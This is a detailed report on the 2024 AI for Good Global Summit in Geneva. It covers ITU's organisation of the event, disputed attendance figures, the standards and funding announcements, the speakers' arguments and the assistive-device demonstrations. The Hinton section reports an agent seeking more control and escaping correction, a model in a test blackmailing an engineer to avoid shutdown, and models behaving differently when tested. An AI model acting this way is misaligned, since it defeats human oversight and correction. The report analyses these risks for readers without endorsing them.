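# The AI for Good Global Summit 2024: programme, speakers and demonstrations

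## Who organised the summit, what was on the programme and how many came

The AI for Good Global Summit is a yearly conference in Geneva where UN agencies, governments, companies and researchers discuss and demonstrate uses of artificial intelligence for social and economic development. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies, organises it. The 2024 summit took place on 30 and 31 May at the International Conference Centre Geneva, after a day of policy talks called AI Governance Day on 29 May. Several thousand people attended, though published attendance figures differ by a factor of two.

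### The organisers

ITU was founded in 1865. Its traditional work is coordinating the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits and writing the technical standards that let networks connect to one another. At the time of the summit, its members were 193 states and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a programme to find practical uses of AI that help reach the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states have adopted. The summit is the programme's main gathering. For the rest of the year AI for Good runs mostly online, with more than 160 virtual events annually and a community networking site called Neural Network. These figures come from ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024), or the Snapshot Report, the official summary that ITU wrote with the consultancy Deloitte.

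ITU usually credits "over 40" other UN agencies as partners, but its figures vary. Its *Annual report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2025) gives 27, more than 40 and 47 in one short section, and a presentation that ITU prepared for its 2025 summit puts the 2024 figure above 50. Some of the variation probably comes from counting different things. Forty-seven is also the number of agencies in a catalogue of UN projects on AI that came out the same week as the summit, so it may be a count of the agencies that work on AI rather than those that helped with the event. The annual report says that 27 partners were "involved" in the summit, which may be the closest figure to the number of active participants, but ITU does not confirm this.

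UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published that catalogue jointly with ITU. It covers more than 400 projects, according to Electronic Specifier's *United Nations AI meet gives everyone a voice*, a trade-press article that reads like ITU's own closing announcement. The United Nations University agreed to produce a report with ITU that would draw on the nearly 10,000 academic experts in the AI for Good community. The UN Development Programme brought an example from its election work, a platform that flags suspicious content for human fact-checkers, its chief digital officer, Robert Opp, told UN News in *AI for Good Summit* (2024). In the same report, a Google manager described a "flood hub" that her company was developing with the World Meteorological Organization to forecast disasters up to seven days ahead. ITU also lists the World Health Organization, the Food and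 Agriculture Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank among the agencies that send officials, but does not describe what each contributed.

The Swiss government was "co-convener". ITU does not define the role, but it lists the co-convener first among the sponsors, above the "diamond" and "gold" tiers, which suggests support in money or in kind. Alexandre Fasel, the state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, spoke at the event and recommended the summit's cooperation across UN agencies as a blueprint for governing AI. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, the event's web page, lists Amazon Web Services as a gold sponsor, and the software company Salesforce and the consultancy EY as "networking and session partners", but does not give the sums. Deloitte helped write the official summary, the Snapshot Report, which is an organiser's account of its own event and is promotional throughout.

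### The programme

In its *AI for Good Global Summit 2024 brochure*, ITU planned expert workshops on machine learning for 27 and 28 May, AI Governance Day for the 29th and then the summit itself, along with artistic performances, receptions and dinners. It also promised that no parallel sessions would run while the main stage was live. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the final programme. The venue had three stages (Centre, Frontier and SDG), UN News counted more than 80 talks, panels and workshops, and ITU later counted more than 100 sessions. Either the main stage was empty for much of the time or ITU did not keep to the rule.

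More than 100 exhibitors set up in the halls around the stages. ITU's online catalogue for the event included walking exoskeletons, humanoid robots, a tool that measures water with cosmic rays and software that analyses babies' crying.

The Snapshot Report singles out accessibility, climate and health as themes. Accessibility had the most striking demonstrations, several of them devices for people who cannot walk, see or speak. Disaster response came up in the flood-forecasting work and again in the youth programme. One worry was deepfakes, realistic fake images, sound or video made with AI, in a year when an unusually large share of the world was voting. The other was the digital divide. ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, opened the summit by pointing out that 2.6 billion people, a third of humanity, were still offline and so had no part in AI.

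ITU also held contests at the summit, including the AI for Good Innovation Factory, a competition for start-ups whose products serve the SDGs. After a year-long search, four finalists each had four minutes to pitch to a panel of judges on the Frontier Stage at the end of the first day. Their subjects included water waste, mobility and continuous learning. The winner was Taylor Shead, founder of the American company Stemuli, which teaches through a video game set in a virtual world. The game uses AI to fit lessons to each player's interests and possible careers. The company aims particularly to help pupils whom ordinary schooling serves badly. The prize was for the pitch, and neither the Snapshot Report nor the annual report gives evidence of how much pupils learn from the game.

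In the Youth Zone, 11 partner organisations ran nine workshops over the two days for 300 participants, including adults. The Swiss technical university EPFL used model "smart cars" to teach how a vehicle detects and analyses its surroundings. In the Robotics for Good Youth Challenge, participants built and programmed robots for humanitarian tasks. The next round of the challenge was about disaster response. ITU also ran an art contest, Canvas of the Future, with the stock-image company Shutterstock, which drew nearly 100 entries from 37 countries. The Snapshot Report features one work, by Baris Gencel, a digital director at a fashion group in Shanghai, who blended human faces with those of endangered animals.

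The work on AI case studies drew a smaller audience than other parts of the programme but produced more written material. In February 2024 ITU had asked for worked examples of AI serving the SDGs. It received 219 submissions from 38 countries and released an interim collection of 40 at the summit. A companion study examined 16 cases in transport, farming, health and disaster management and identified seven conditions that make a country or sector "ready" for AI, including open data, access to research and enough computing power.

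The AI summit shared its week with the WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event, which matters for the numbers below. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) is a UN process on digital development that goes back to 2003, and "WSIS+20" refers to the twenty-year review it was preparing for in 2024. According to a notice from ITU (2024), the forum ran from 27 to 31 May. It used the same conference centre as AI Governance Day for the first three days, then moved to ITU's headquarters on 30 and 31 May, when the AI summit was on. The forum had 227 sessions and 42 ministers. ITU (2024) told journalists beforehand that a single press badge covered all the events, and Bogdan-Martin presented the pairing as a way to bring the two communities together.

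### How many people came

ITU, UN News and the trade press published different attendance figures. UN News' *Global AI summit tackles misinformation and deepfakes* (2024), written at the end of the week, gives the highest figure for Geneva itself. ITU's later documents give roughly half that number.

| Source | In Geneva | Online | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, event web page | 5,000 participants | 27,000 members | not given |
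| UN News | 10,000 registered | more than 25,000 | 145 |
| Electronic Specifier | "thousands" | 10,000 | not given |
| ITU, Snapshot Report | 5,000+ attendees | 35,000 Neural Network users | 147 |
| ITU, annual report for 2024 | 5,000+ on site | 35,000 Neural Network members; a wider online community of 137,000 | 183 |
| ITU, presentation for 2025 | 5,000+ attendees | more than 36,000 members | 147 |

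The biggest gap, 10,000 against 5,000, arises mostly because UN News reported how many people registered, while the later documents give the number who attended. Free or cheap events often lose many of their registrants before the doors open. Some people may also have given up outside, since UN News described the summit as oversubscribed, with a queue hundreds of metres long. The registration total may also have included people who signed up for WSIS, the UN event running alongside the summit. UN News placed the AI summit at "ITU headquarters", where WSIS was being held on those days, so its reporters, or whoever briefed them, may have mixed up the two events.

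On 17 June the policy consultancy Access Partnership, which had taken part in the summit, published *Key Takeaways from the AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (2024). It reported "over 10,000 in-person" participants in Geneva, another 25,000 online and 145 countries represented. The figures match those of UN News, but Access Partnership counted registrations as in-person attendance. The opening line of the UN News story was also unclear. It described 25,000 enthusiasts "and robots" adding their voices at a conference in Geneva, although the body of the story makes clear that the 25,000 were online. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, then repeated that line (IISD, 2024). The better figure for the number of people physically present is 5,000 or a little more.

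The online figures include both audience counts and membership totals. Those between 27,000 and 36,000 count members of the Neural Network, who may not have watched anything during the two days. They rise from one document to the next because the platform was growing, and membership had passed 43,000 by the time of ITU's presentation for 2025. The trade-press figure of 10,000 online participants looks more like an actual audience, but UN News reported more than 25,000 people taking part in sessions online, and the sources don't explain the difference.

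The Snapshot Report gives more than 700 speakers "over the Summit's three days", though its first page lists only two days for the summit. The third must be AI Governance Day, 29 May. It is unclear whether the 5,000 attendees also include people who came only that day, but ITU's presentation gives the figure for "2 days", which suggests that they do not.

Other differences are unexplained. The annual report's figure of 183 countries probably includes online participants, since 147 were represented in Geneva, but the report does not say so. The Snapshot Report counts 35,000 Neural Network users in 103 countries, while UN News reported 30,000 members in 180. The annual report also attributes its 5,000 on-site participants to the AI summit in one passage and to the summit "combined with" the WSIS+20 event in another. The second reading would mean that the AI summit alone drew fewer than 5,000.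 The first seems more likely, because the Snapshot Report and the presentation both give the figure for the summit alone.

According to ITU's breakdown of attendees, 43% were women. Industry was the largest group at 18%, ahead of academia (14%) and government (13%), and students made up 6%. Europe accounted for 62% of attendees, Asia and the Pacific for 13%, North America for 12%, Africa for 5%, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 4%. Roughly three quarters came from developed countries. This is unsurprising, since Geneva is expensive to reach from most of the world, but it is hard to reconcile with Bogdan-Martin's statement in her closing speech that the summit had given developing countries an equal seat at the table. Many of the 147 countries represented may have had only a handful of delegates.

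The totals reported for the next two summits are more than twice the 2024 figure of 5,000, but they include the WSIS event, which the 2024 figure most likely leaves out. ITU (2025) reported over 11,000 participants from 169 countries in its closing release for the 2025 summit, and ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives over 12,000 from 177. The summit probably did grow, since in 2025 it moved to Palexpo, Geneva's largest convention centre, but these totals cannot show by how much. Between 2025 and 2026, which were counted on at least a similar basis, the joint total rose by about a thousand people.

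### What ITU announced, and what became of it

At the 2024 summit, ITU and the two other big international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), said they would develop AI standards within one framework. They also started a collaboration on watermarking AI output, checking whether media is authentic, and detecting deepfakes. A watermark here is an invisible signature in a photo, video or sound file that software can read to tell whether someone has altered the file or generated it with AI. UNOG Newsroom's *AI For Good Summit 2024* (2024) listed the collaboration's other expected members as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols, and two groups that work on labels recording where a file came from, the Content Authenticity Initiative and the Coalition for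 Content Provenance and Authenticity.

Bogdan-Martin (2024) said in *Closing remarks* that watermarking techniques already exist but do not work across different technologies. Without a shared standard that lets one company's detector read another company's mark, a newspaper or an election office would need a separate tool for every image generator in use.

The work has progressed since then, but slowly. ITU, ISO and IEC held a first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi in October 2024 (ITU, 2024). In July 2025 the collaboration released two papers, one on technical standards for multimedia authenticity and one on policy, and ITU launched a database of existing AI standards. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), dated December 2025, the database had grown to over 700 standards and technical publications, and a second standards summit had adopted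 a "Seoul Declaration" on responsible AI. The same report calls the two papers the collaboration's "initial outputs". The Snapshot Report had referred to "a global standard" for watermarking, authenticity and deepfake detection. A year and a half later, the collaboration had surveyed the field and produced some advice for governments, which is useful groundwork but still some way from such a standard.

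The second announcement was the AI for Good Impact Initiative, which Bogdan-Martin launched on 30 May with more than US$2 million in financial commitments. It aims to connect people who build AI tools with "problem owners", such as a ministry or an aid agency, and to find funding for the most promising solutions in every region and for each of the 17 goals. US$2 million is very little for that scope, under US$120,000 per goal, and ITU also asked for computing resources, data sets and expertise. A separate campaign at the summit accounts for a much larger sum, US$1.7 billion. In that campaign, seven organisations pledged to use AI for digital inclusion, especially for women, girls and people with disabilities.

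By 2026 the Impact Initiative had become mainly a training and events programme. It held regional meetings in India in 2024 and scheduled one for South Africa in October 2025. In January 2025 ITU set up the Initiative's AI Skills Coalition with the UN Development Programme, aiming to train 10,000 people that year. The coalition announced three more partners at the 2026 summit. A network for AI practitioners aged 18 to 30 had more than 650 members in over 100 local hubs by December 2025. ITU describes the Initiative's results in terms of programmes, hubs and members, which makes it harder to trace what the original US$2 million paid for. The Innovation Factory, the youth robotics challenge and Canvas of the Future were still on the summit programme in July 2026.

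## What the main speakers argued

### Bogdan-Martin's three wishes

To illustrate the digital divide, Doreen Bogdan-Martin opened the summit on 30 May by asking people in the hall to look at the neighbour on each side and imagine that one of them had never used the internet. In her 18-minute speech, which Digital Watch's *Opening keynote* (2024) transcribed, she described AI as a genie already out of its bottle and made three wishes.

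The first was to use AI to rescue the SDGs, which are behind schedule. AI could speed up progress on 70% of the SDG targets, according to the prepared text that ITU published. The Snapshot Report is more cautious, attributing to "some studies" the idea that AI could help with 70% of the SDGs. These claims differ because there are 17 goals but 169 targets. Neither document names the studies.

Her second wish was for inclusive innovation, and she gave two start-ups as examples. Bioniks, from Pakistan, fitted a four-year-old boy with a bionic arm. Ultrasound AI, from the United States, predicts premature births and had helped dozens of mothers in Ghana. Both products sound useful, but neither brings anyone online, and none of her three wishes was to connect the offline third of humanity she had mentioned at the start.

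The third wish was for safe AI. Bogdan-Martin called 2024 the biggest election year in history and said that deepfakes threatened democracy and young people's mental health. Her main remedy was technical standards. She also worried that countries would write incompatible rules, and that most countries would have no part in writing them. In a survey at the start of 2024, ITU found that 85% of its member states had no AI regulations or policies.

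### Hinton on digital minds

The most detailed argument of the summit came the next afternoon, when Geoffrey Hinton spoke by video link with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the systems of simple connected units behind today's AI, and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He told Thompson that he left Google in 2023 because he was 75 and ready to retire, but also because he wanted to speak freely about the threat AI might pose to human survival. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024) provides a machine-generated transcript of the conversation, which contains some obvious errors.

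For 50 years, Hinton had assumed that making computers more like brains would make them better. He changed his mind while trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on 30 watts instead of megawatts. He came to think that digital computers had an advantage no brain could have, because they allow exact copies.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. To learn from a piece of text, the computer calculates a gradient, which is a list of how much each weight should go up or down to reduce the error. Now take *n* identical copies of the network and give each a different text. The computer averages their gradients and makes the same change to every copy:

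new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has learned from all *n* texts after reading only one. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. Someone who hears a sentence has to work out how to change their own connections so that they might have said it. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, while Hinton put the exchange between digital copies at trillions of bits.

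The mechanism is uncontroversial, since companies train large models in roughly this way, and it explains how one model can hold more knowledge than any person. But Hinton went further and called digital systems "a better form of intelligence". That doesn't follow so easily, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, using very little power.

LeCun, then at Meta, disagreed with Hinton about how capable the systems were. By Hinton's account, LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent. At the 2025 summit, Thompson again put LeCun's case to Hinton, arguing that language models have no proper model of the world, learn mostly from text and can't plan (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Hinton replied that they were improving on every count. Thompson also raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers in which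 reasoning models broke down as logic puzzles got harder. Hinton thought this showed only that the models weren't very good at reasoning, since people also give up on puzzles that are too hard for them. Models have since become much better at hard problems, which favours his reading.

He was less convincing on whether models understand language "in the same way as we understand". His evidence was mainly historical. In 1985 he built a tiny model to explain how people grasp meaning. It predicted the next word in sequences of three and represented each word as a set of interacting features, which combined two rival theories of meaning. Today's models descend from that idea. This makes them a serious candidate for a theory of human understanding, but it isn't evidence that brains work that way.

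### The chatbot and the prism

Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to Thompson that subjective experience might separate people from machines. Hinton said that AI systems already had it.

Hinton argued that someone who reports seeing little pink elephants, knowing there are none, is explaining how their perception has gone wrong. They do this by describing what the world would have to contain for their perception to be right. In his view, the elephants are hypothetical objects in the ordinary world. The report therefore doesn't require the inner theatre that he said most people imagine, where the speaker watches elephants made of a special mental stuff that philosophers call qualia.

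He then applied this to a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts an object straight ahead and asks the chatbot to point at it, and it does. They then secretly put a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points off to one side. When they tell it about the prism, it answers that the light must have bent, and that it had the subjective experience of the object being to one side. Hinton claimed that the chatbot would be using the phrase "subjective experience" exactly as people do.

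An obvious objection is that Hinton explains what the chatbot's words mean but not whether seeing the object feels like anything to it, which is what people wonder about. A simple camera that logged "this reading would be correct if the object were ten degrees to the left" would come close to meeting his definition, but few people would say it has experiences. A chatbot trained on human writing would also learn to talk about experiences whether or not it felt anything. Hinton could answer that these objections assume the inner theatre he rejects. Pain is harder for him to explain, because it is much less clear what state of the world would make an ache "correct" than what would make a visual perception correct. Thompson had first asked about a machine that is told something has hit it, but Hinton answered with a case about vision. Hinton said he had no full account of consciousness, and the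 prism example at most removes one reason for denying that machines have experiences.

### Why a model's answer may have no simple explanation

Hinton also doubted that looking inside a model would show why it gave an answer. He asked Thompson to imagine a yes-or-no question on which 600,000 weak regularities in the data point to yes and 300,000 equally weak ones point to no. The answer is clearly yes, but a full explanation would have to list all 900,000 regularities.

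Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regularities are independent and each shifts the log-odds, a standard measure of the weight of evidence, by 0.0001. One regularity provides almost no evidence, but the surplus of 300,000 adds up to 30, or odds of about ten trillion to one. Deleting any thousand of the regularities for yes lowers the total only to 29.9, so no short list of them can count as "the reason".

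Thompson countered with the example of Golden Gate Claude. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found the internal activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude and turned it up, and the model then set a love story on the bridge. Thompson asked whether someone could do the same for compassion. Hinton said it would be better to train a model on examples of empathy. He had once tried adjusting a small network by hand, using one mouse button to shrink a weight, another to enlarge it and a third to display it. He found this very difficult because the effect of a neuron deep in a network depends on what all the others are doing.

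That is a good argument against studying neurons one at a time, but Anthropic's researchers had looked for patterns spread across many neurons. Thousands of weak regularities may feed into one such pattern, in which case a short explanation can be roughly right. In 2025 and 2026 researchers got better at turning some of a model's internal activity into readable text, but a complete account of how a large model works has proved much harder. Hinton's doubts about full explanations have held up, though he probably underrated partial ones.

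Hinton was more hopeful about measuring bias, which doesn't require an explanation of the model's decisions. People behave differently when they know someone is examining them, but an engineer can freeze a model's weights and test it as often as necessary. He wanted a system less biased than the people it replaces. Freezing the weights stops a model from learning during the test, but a capable model could still respond differently to a question that looks like a test.

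### "Get more control"

Hinton's main fear was that AI agents might try to take control. He argued that useful agents have to be able to set their own sub-goals. For example, an agent that has to get someone from Europe to North America needs to get them to the airport first. The sub-goal "get more control" helps with almost any task, so an agent may adopt it without any ill will. It might eventually conclude that it could serve people best by controlling everything. If it then came to care slightly more about itself than about them, Hinton said, "we'd be done for".

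Thompson imagined an agent tying him up and throwing him into a car to get him to his flight on time. Hinton thought a very intelligent system should be able to avoid harm that obvious. The argument also requires that the agent gain enough power to escape correction and that its training fail to make it care about people, neither of which follows from a general reason to want control.

In 2025 Hinton pointed to a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off, although nobody had trained it to. He probably meant a test by Anthropic, whose researchers had invented the scenario and left the model few other options. The test is evidence that such behaviour can arise without anyone designing it, which LeCun had doubted, but it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Hinton put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at about 20%,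 and called such numbers "gut feelings".

Hinton's record on timing is a reason to treat his forecasts with caution. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images. "I was wrong," he told Thompson in Geneva, and he gave it another five to ten years. He blamed medicine's slowness to adopt new tools and his own overestimate of short-term progress. In 2025 he said he had been off by a factor of about three, which would mean 15 years instead of five and put the date near 2031. He was right about the direction, though, since by 2024 he judged AI comparable with quite good experts on many kinds of image. His larger hope for medicine was a family doctor who could draw on the records of 100 million patients.

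### What Hinton wanted governments to do

Hinton expected AI to make education more equal by giving every child the sort of private tutor who had taken him to the top of his German class. But he expected it to make wealth less equal, because the gains from higher productivity would go to the rich, and he wasn't confident that it would create as many jobs as it destroyed. He had therefore recommended to the British prime minister's advisers something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

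Hinton mainly proposed that governments make AI companies devote resources to safety comparable to what they spend on making systems more capable, much as governments can make oil companies clean up their waste. Altman had given the impression the day before that OpenAI took safety seriously. Hinton replied that recent departures from its safety team, shortly before staff could sell their shares, showed that profit was taking priority. He didn't say how a regulator would measure "comparable". The same training work can make a model both safer and more useful, so a company could meet a spending rule largely by relabelling existing work as safety.

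Thompson asked whether the UN should set up its own safety institute. Hinton doubted that it could afford one and said he would rather it spent the money feeding people in Gaza. He said even Canada's recent $2 billion for computing was negligible compared with what the big companies could spend. The small budget of ITU's Impact Initiative tends to support his view.

For elections, Hinton suggested "inoculating" voters. About a month before polling day, wealthy donors would pay to broadcast convincing fake political advertisements, each ending with an announcement that it was fake, so that viewers would learn to distrust what they see. To let them check real videos, he borrowed an idea from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Each video would open with a QR code linking to a website, and the same video would have to be on that site. The link alone would not be enough, because a fake video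 could also link to the real Trump campaign site.

The second half of the plan is sounder than the first. Anyone could cut the announcement off a fake advertisement and repost the rest. General suspicion also helps a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025) reports that Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, told the 2025 summit that the cases his group had helped to verify included real footage that looked fake. The QR code would work well for official campaign videos, but a bystander's recording of a candidate has no official website to confirm it.

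### Harris and Azhar on competition

Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American group critical of social media, explained why even well-intentioned companies might not slow down by themselves. The Star's *UN* (2024) reported him saying that the race for market dominance drives OpenAI and Google most. A company that pauses for safety falls behind one that doesn't. Harris drew a comparison with social media, which companies had presented as a way to connect people but which also brought addiction and viral misinformation.

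Harris wanted a new agency to audit AI systems and suggested using AI to speed up lawmaking. Omoro reports in *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit* that he said 30 people were publishing papers on AI capabilities for every one publishing on safety. In a summary on a Stockholm University website, iPRIS quotes him as saying the gap in total resources was a thousand to one. The two figures could both be true if capability work needs far more money and computing per paper. Neither account gives a source for his numbers. If the larger one is even roughly right, Hinton's "comparable resources" would mean an enormous shift.

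Azeem Azhar, founder of the technology newsletter Exponential View, said that AI "tends to winner-take all" and that the rewards were so high that companies had begun an "unseemly landgrab" (Gulf Times, 2024). Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little, which favours companies that are already large. So far, though, several companies are competing at the front and none has taken the whole market. Azhar also described an energy company in Tanzania that had used data from the firm Atlas AI to find 75,000 households that could benefit from solar power.

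### Lenier on energy, Chowdhury on deepfakes

Sage Lenier, an environmental educator, called for regulators to oversee AI's environmental impact. She said data centres were using 2% of the world's energy, according to the summary on AI for Good's *Global Summit* news page. The figure was probably for electricity, which is only about a fifth of the energy people use. *AI for a Greener Future*, an article by NVIDIA, which sells chips to data centres, cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 1.5% of global electricity for 2024. Data centres also do much besides AI. But the same article says their share could reach 6% by 2035, and Lenier was concerned about the growth.

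The subject came up again at the 2025 summit. Bustos Iliescu reported for AI for Good that Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, objected to sorting AI into a kind that helps the climate and a kind that hurts it, and wanted people to look at its full environmental footprint.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, questioned the summit's focus on detecting deepfakes. She told UN News that misinformation is also a matter of social engineering, or manipulating people. Those behind it create fake accounts that seem to show support for an opinion, and may talk to individuals over time to draw them in. AI can help with all of this. Detection was "part of the solution", she said, but not all of it. This is a limit of the standards that ITU was promoting, because a watermark can help to identify an artificial video but not fake accounts that post ordinary text.

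### Who was announced and who came

On 1 February, ITU (2024) published a list of "confirmed" speakers. Hinton and Altman appeared by video link, as planned. Records of whether six others appeared are less complete.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading writer on AI safety, took part in AI Governance Day, before the main summit. He argued that AI should have to meet requirements before sale, as aircraft need airworthiness certificates and medicines need clinical trials. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day* report, he also said that companies had to do much more safety research because universities and governments had tiny resources by comparison, which is consistent with Hinton's case for making companies pay.

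The economist Daron Acemoglu gave an online AI for Good talk on 19 June, nearly three weeks after the summit. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative lists it as "Can we have pro-worker AI?" According to UN Web TV, he presented scenarios for work in 2030 that depended on choices by governments and businesses as well as on the technology. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus spoke about steering AI towards human values at an AI for Good event in Shanghai. Neither talk is evidence that its speaker also appeared in Geneva. Vincent Vanhoucke, a robotics researcher, is listed on the page for AI for Good's *UN Leaders Roundtable Lunch*, but that doesn't establish that he spoke at the 2024 summit. It is also unclear whether Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, took part.

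Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI and now leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, almost certainly didn't speak at the 2024 summit. In *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), she said that the organisers invited her to join a panel every year and she always declined. She accepted in 2025 only because they offered her a keynote.

About two hours before that speech, on 8 July 2025, organisers told Birhane that she must change her slides or give an informal interview instead. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide about Meta's alleged use of illegally shared data. She refused to remove a slide headed "no AI for war crimes", which showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos to avoid singling those companies out,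 but eventually let her show it unchanged. Amazon's cloud business had sponsored the 2024 summit, though that doesn't prove that sponsorship was the reason for the organisers' demands. Birhane said the summit had come to serve the AI industry. Goudarzi's interview includes no reply from ITU.

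## Brain-machine interfaces and assistive devices shown on stage

At lunchtime on 31 May, seven developers showed reporters devices for people who cannot speak, see, walk or use their hands. Only three of the devices read signals from the brain, although ITU (2024) had billed the press conference as a showcase of "mind-controlled machines". Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, said there that nobody could regulate these technologies well without experiencing and understanding them (Bustos Iliescu, 2024, *Brain Machine Interface Press Conference at AI for Good Global Summit 2024*). Being exact about what each device measures matters for regulation because, for example, a law that protects brain data does nothing for users of a device that collects none.

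| Device | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Unbabel's Halo | Forehead muscles | Speaks a reply that the user selects |
| University of Texas hand exoskeleton | Brain signals | Moves the user's hand |
| Inclusive Brains' Prometheus | Brain signals combined with other body signals | Sends messages, moves a robotic arm |
| Cognixion's ONE Axon-R | Brain signals | Lets the user hold a conversation in text |
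| Wandercraft's exoskeleton | Joystick and motion sensor | Moves the user's legs to walk |
| .lumen glasses | Cameras and other sensors | Guide a blind user by touch |
| AI suitcase | Camera and other sensors | Leads a blind user by the handle |

### How a brain-machine interface works

A brain-machine interface (BMI) measures brain activity, infers what the person is trying to do and sends a command to a device. Research on animals began in 1970, and in 1998 a person with an implanted BMI moved a cursor on a screen, according to Science-Based Medicine.

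Implanted electrodes give the clearest signal because they sit close to the neurons, but they require surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) needs only electrodes on the scalp. Skin and bone blur the signal, so each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, and the voltages are tiny. Electromyography (EMG) records electrical signals from muscles, which are usually much stronger. An EMG device can use a raised eyebrow as a command, although the same movement can spoil an EEG recording.

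Suppose someone wants to close a motorised glove by imagining that they are closing their right hand. While the hand is at rest, the brain area that controls it produces a rhythm of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second. The rhythm weakens when the person moves the hand or imagines moving it, mostly on the left side of the head. The computer records perhaps one second of EEG, filters out other frequencies and calculates the power of the rhythm on each side. These two numbers are the "features". A simple classifier combines them into a score:

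score = b + w₁ × log(left power) + w₂ × log(right power)

The glove closes if the score is above zero. In an earlier calibration session, the person imagines the movement on cue, and the computer finds the values of b and the two weights that best separate those moments from rest. One second of EEG is noisy, so many systems wait until several scores in a row agree before they start the motor. Waiting prevents mistakes but slows the device, so an accuracy figure means little unless the speed is also given.

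### Halo and the raised eyebrow

The demonstration that people remembered best used Halo, a system from the Lisbon translation company Unbabel that is not a BMI in this sense. Luís Oliveira had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and had lost his speech early in 2023. He answered questions through Halo live on screen from Portugal.

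Oliveira wore a headband with EMG sensors. The developers had tried EEG first but found it too noisy to control, a member of the team said in a talk transcribed in Mindstone's *Halo*. At the summit, a colleague typed a question in Portuguese and a language model drafted several possible answers. Oliveira heard them read out and moved his eyebrow to choose one. Halo then spoke the answer in his own voice, which an OpenAI model had recreated from old recordings, including WhatsApp messages to his wife. Asked how he felt about being at the summit, he answered that he was honoured and very excited. He began to cry when he heard himself. Other speakers at the summit were worried about the use of voice cloning in deepfakes.

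The language model's answers sound personal because Unbabel gives it a file on the user, which the company calls an "AI persona". *Augmenting Human Communication with AI* (Farinha, 2025), a set of slides by Halo's product lead, describes the method as retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of the user's preferences, relationships and past conversations for material relevant to the question, then passes it to the model with the question. The material comes from questionnaires, family members, therapists and earlier use.

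This makes Halo fast but leaves most of the composing to the model. Accepting or rejecting a suggested reply conveys at most one bit of information, while the reply may run to twenty words. If none of the suggestions is what the user wants to say, they can't correct the wording with the headband. Unbabel also developed a version for eye trackers, which are cameras that let people select letters by looking at them. Users of that version can edit a suggestion or write their own. Eye trackers are slow, though, and unlike the headband, they can need recalibrating when the light changes.

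UN News later reported that Halo had "translated his thoughts into words" (Lennon (2024), in *Summit of the Future Explainer*), and ITU's press invitation had also called it mind-controlled. Halo responds to forehead muscle activity, so it is mind-controlled only in the loose sense that a keyboard is, because every deliberate movement starts with a thought. ITU's Snapshot Report correctly identifies the sensor as EMG but presents Halo as a device for people with locked-in syndrome, which it defines as paralysis of every voluntary muscle except those that move the eyes. People in that condition could not use the headband because they could not move their forehead muscles. ALS usually gets worse, so people who can use Halo today may also lose the ability later.

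Implants can do something closer to what UN News described. They record brain activity as a person tries to speak, and software converts it into words. The first such decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis, in 2021, had a vocabulary of 50 words, and by August 2023 a woman with ALS was using one with 125,000, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. BioWorld reported in August 2024 that an implant developed at UC Davis Health had reached up to 97% accuracy in producing the words another man with ALS was trying to say. Halo has no direct equivalent to this figure because its user approves a sentence the model has already written.

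The evidence for Halo is also much thinner. DailyAI's *Unbabel's AI tool makes telepathic communication possible* gives a speed of around 20 words per minute for an early version, but cites no trial to support the figure. Neither Farinha's slides nor the Mindstone talk reports a study with a participant count or an error rate. According to the talk, families in the Portuguese ALS association were using Halo at home and reporting bugs, but the partner hospital, São João in Porto, did not yet have it. Farinha quotes a journalist from *The Economist* who called it "a long way from perfect" but astonishing to witness.

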